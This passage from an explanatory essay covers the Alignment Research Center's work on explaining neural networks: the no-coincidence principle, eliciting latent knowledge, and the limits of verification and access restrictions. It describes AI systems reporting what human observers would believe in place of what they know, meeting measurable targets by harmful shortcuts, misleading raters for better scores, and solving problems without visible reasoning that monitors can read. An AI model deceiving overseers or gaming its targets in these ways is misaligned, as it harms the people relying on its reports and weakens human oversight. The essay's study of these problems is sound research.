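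The center's own results are at an early stage. Its researchers can estimate the average output of certain neural networks with random weights more efficiently than by sampling. But training gives networks structure, and the 2026 essay admits that the center doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem that requires explaining such structure. The essay calls continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

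### A reason that only a machine can read

Even if the conjecture is true, it may not help a human reader. The polynomial bound allows the reason to be as long as the circuit, or much longer. The center suspects that a reason about as long as the circuit is enough. A 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* applies the same idea to neural networks, where the hoped-for explanation of a trillion-parameter network would also have about a trillion parameters. At one parameter a second, a person would need nearly 32,000 years to read it, while a computer could read it in minutes.

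*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends the view that neural networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. The Alignment Research Center, however, expects the structures inside networks to be far too complex for people to understand in general. It wants to give the explanation to an algorithm, which would use it to estimate risks or detect unusual behaviour. The no-coincidence principle therefore supports the hope that reasons exist, but offers little hope that people can follow them.

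The conjecture also doesn't imply that anyone can find the reason. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything useful from its code beyond what the program does. A scrambled circuit could still have a short reason, such as the original circuit and a record of the scrambling, but only the person who scrambled it would know that reason. The center hopes to avoid this problem by watching a network's structure form during training. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than 50 per cent.

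### Getting a model to report what it knows

An overseer may not need the reason for a result if the model will honestly answer a question about it. Getting the model to answer honestly is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out what happened, while people see the same image as before.

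We could train the AI to answer "Is the diamond still there?" by rewarding answers that people judge to be correct. But the AI could earn those rewards either by reporting what it knows about the diamond or by reporting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two answers differ only when the camera fools people, and in those cases people would reward the wrong one.

The no-coincidence principle suggests a way to detect the difference. The camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. A program with the full explanation of the AI's predictions could raise an alarm when the AI predicts that the camera will show a diamond for some other reason. The explanation could be a trillion numbers long, because the overseer would only need to hear the alarm.

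This would fall well short of distillation, since the overseer would learn that something was wrong but not how the thief got in. According to the center's 2026 essay, nobody has turned the idea into an exact conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a simpler way to learn what it knows, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

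### Where verification stops

If people can't follow an AI system's reasons, they can still verify its results. This would work very well for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a few people could read the statement and machines could check everything else. Debate might extend the method to claims that a judge can assess in small steps.

But a checker needs an exact statement, and people often don't have one for their goals. A hospital might ask an AI system to bring the average waiting time below 30 minutes. A program can check that number perfectly, but the system could meet the target by discouraging the sickest patients from coming, and a rule against that would leave other loopholes. According to the center's 2026 essay, no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well. Asking people whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem either, because a system can get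 better ratings by misleading them.

Real-world consequences are just as hard to state. A proof that a bridge will stand covers the loads and materials in the engineer's equations, and someone still has to check whether the real bridge matches them. A similar proof about an AI system's actions would have to include equations for how people, markets and other AI systems respond.

Formal proofs about the AI system itself are also difficult because its safety may depend on its parts not interacting in some unlucky way. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that it is hard to prove a lack of structure. Mathematicians have the same trouble proving that the digits of π lack structure.

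Trials can sometimes replace formal statements. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. They could rely on it because they had seen what happened to many patients, and a bad result in one patient didn't harm the rest. People have no such record for a plan they can try only once, or for one whose damage appears years later.

Cheng proposes limiting what a system can do, for example by restricting its access to networks and files. These limits work without anyone understanding the system, but they rule out many of the uses that make it valuable. Someone also has to decide whether to grant a request from the system for more access. Christiano expects current safety methods to fail once people can't recognize malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. He gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will fail before AI is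 broadly superhuman.
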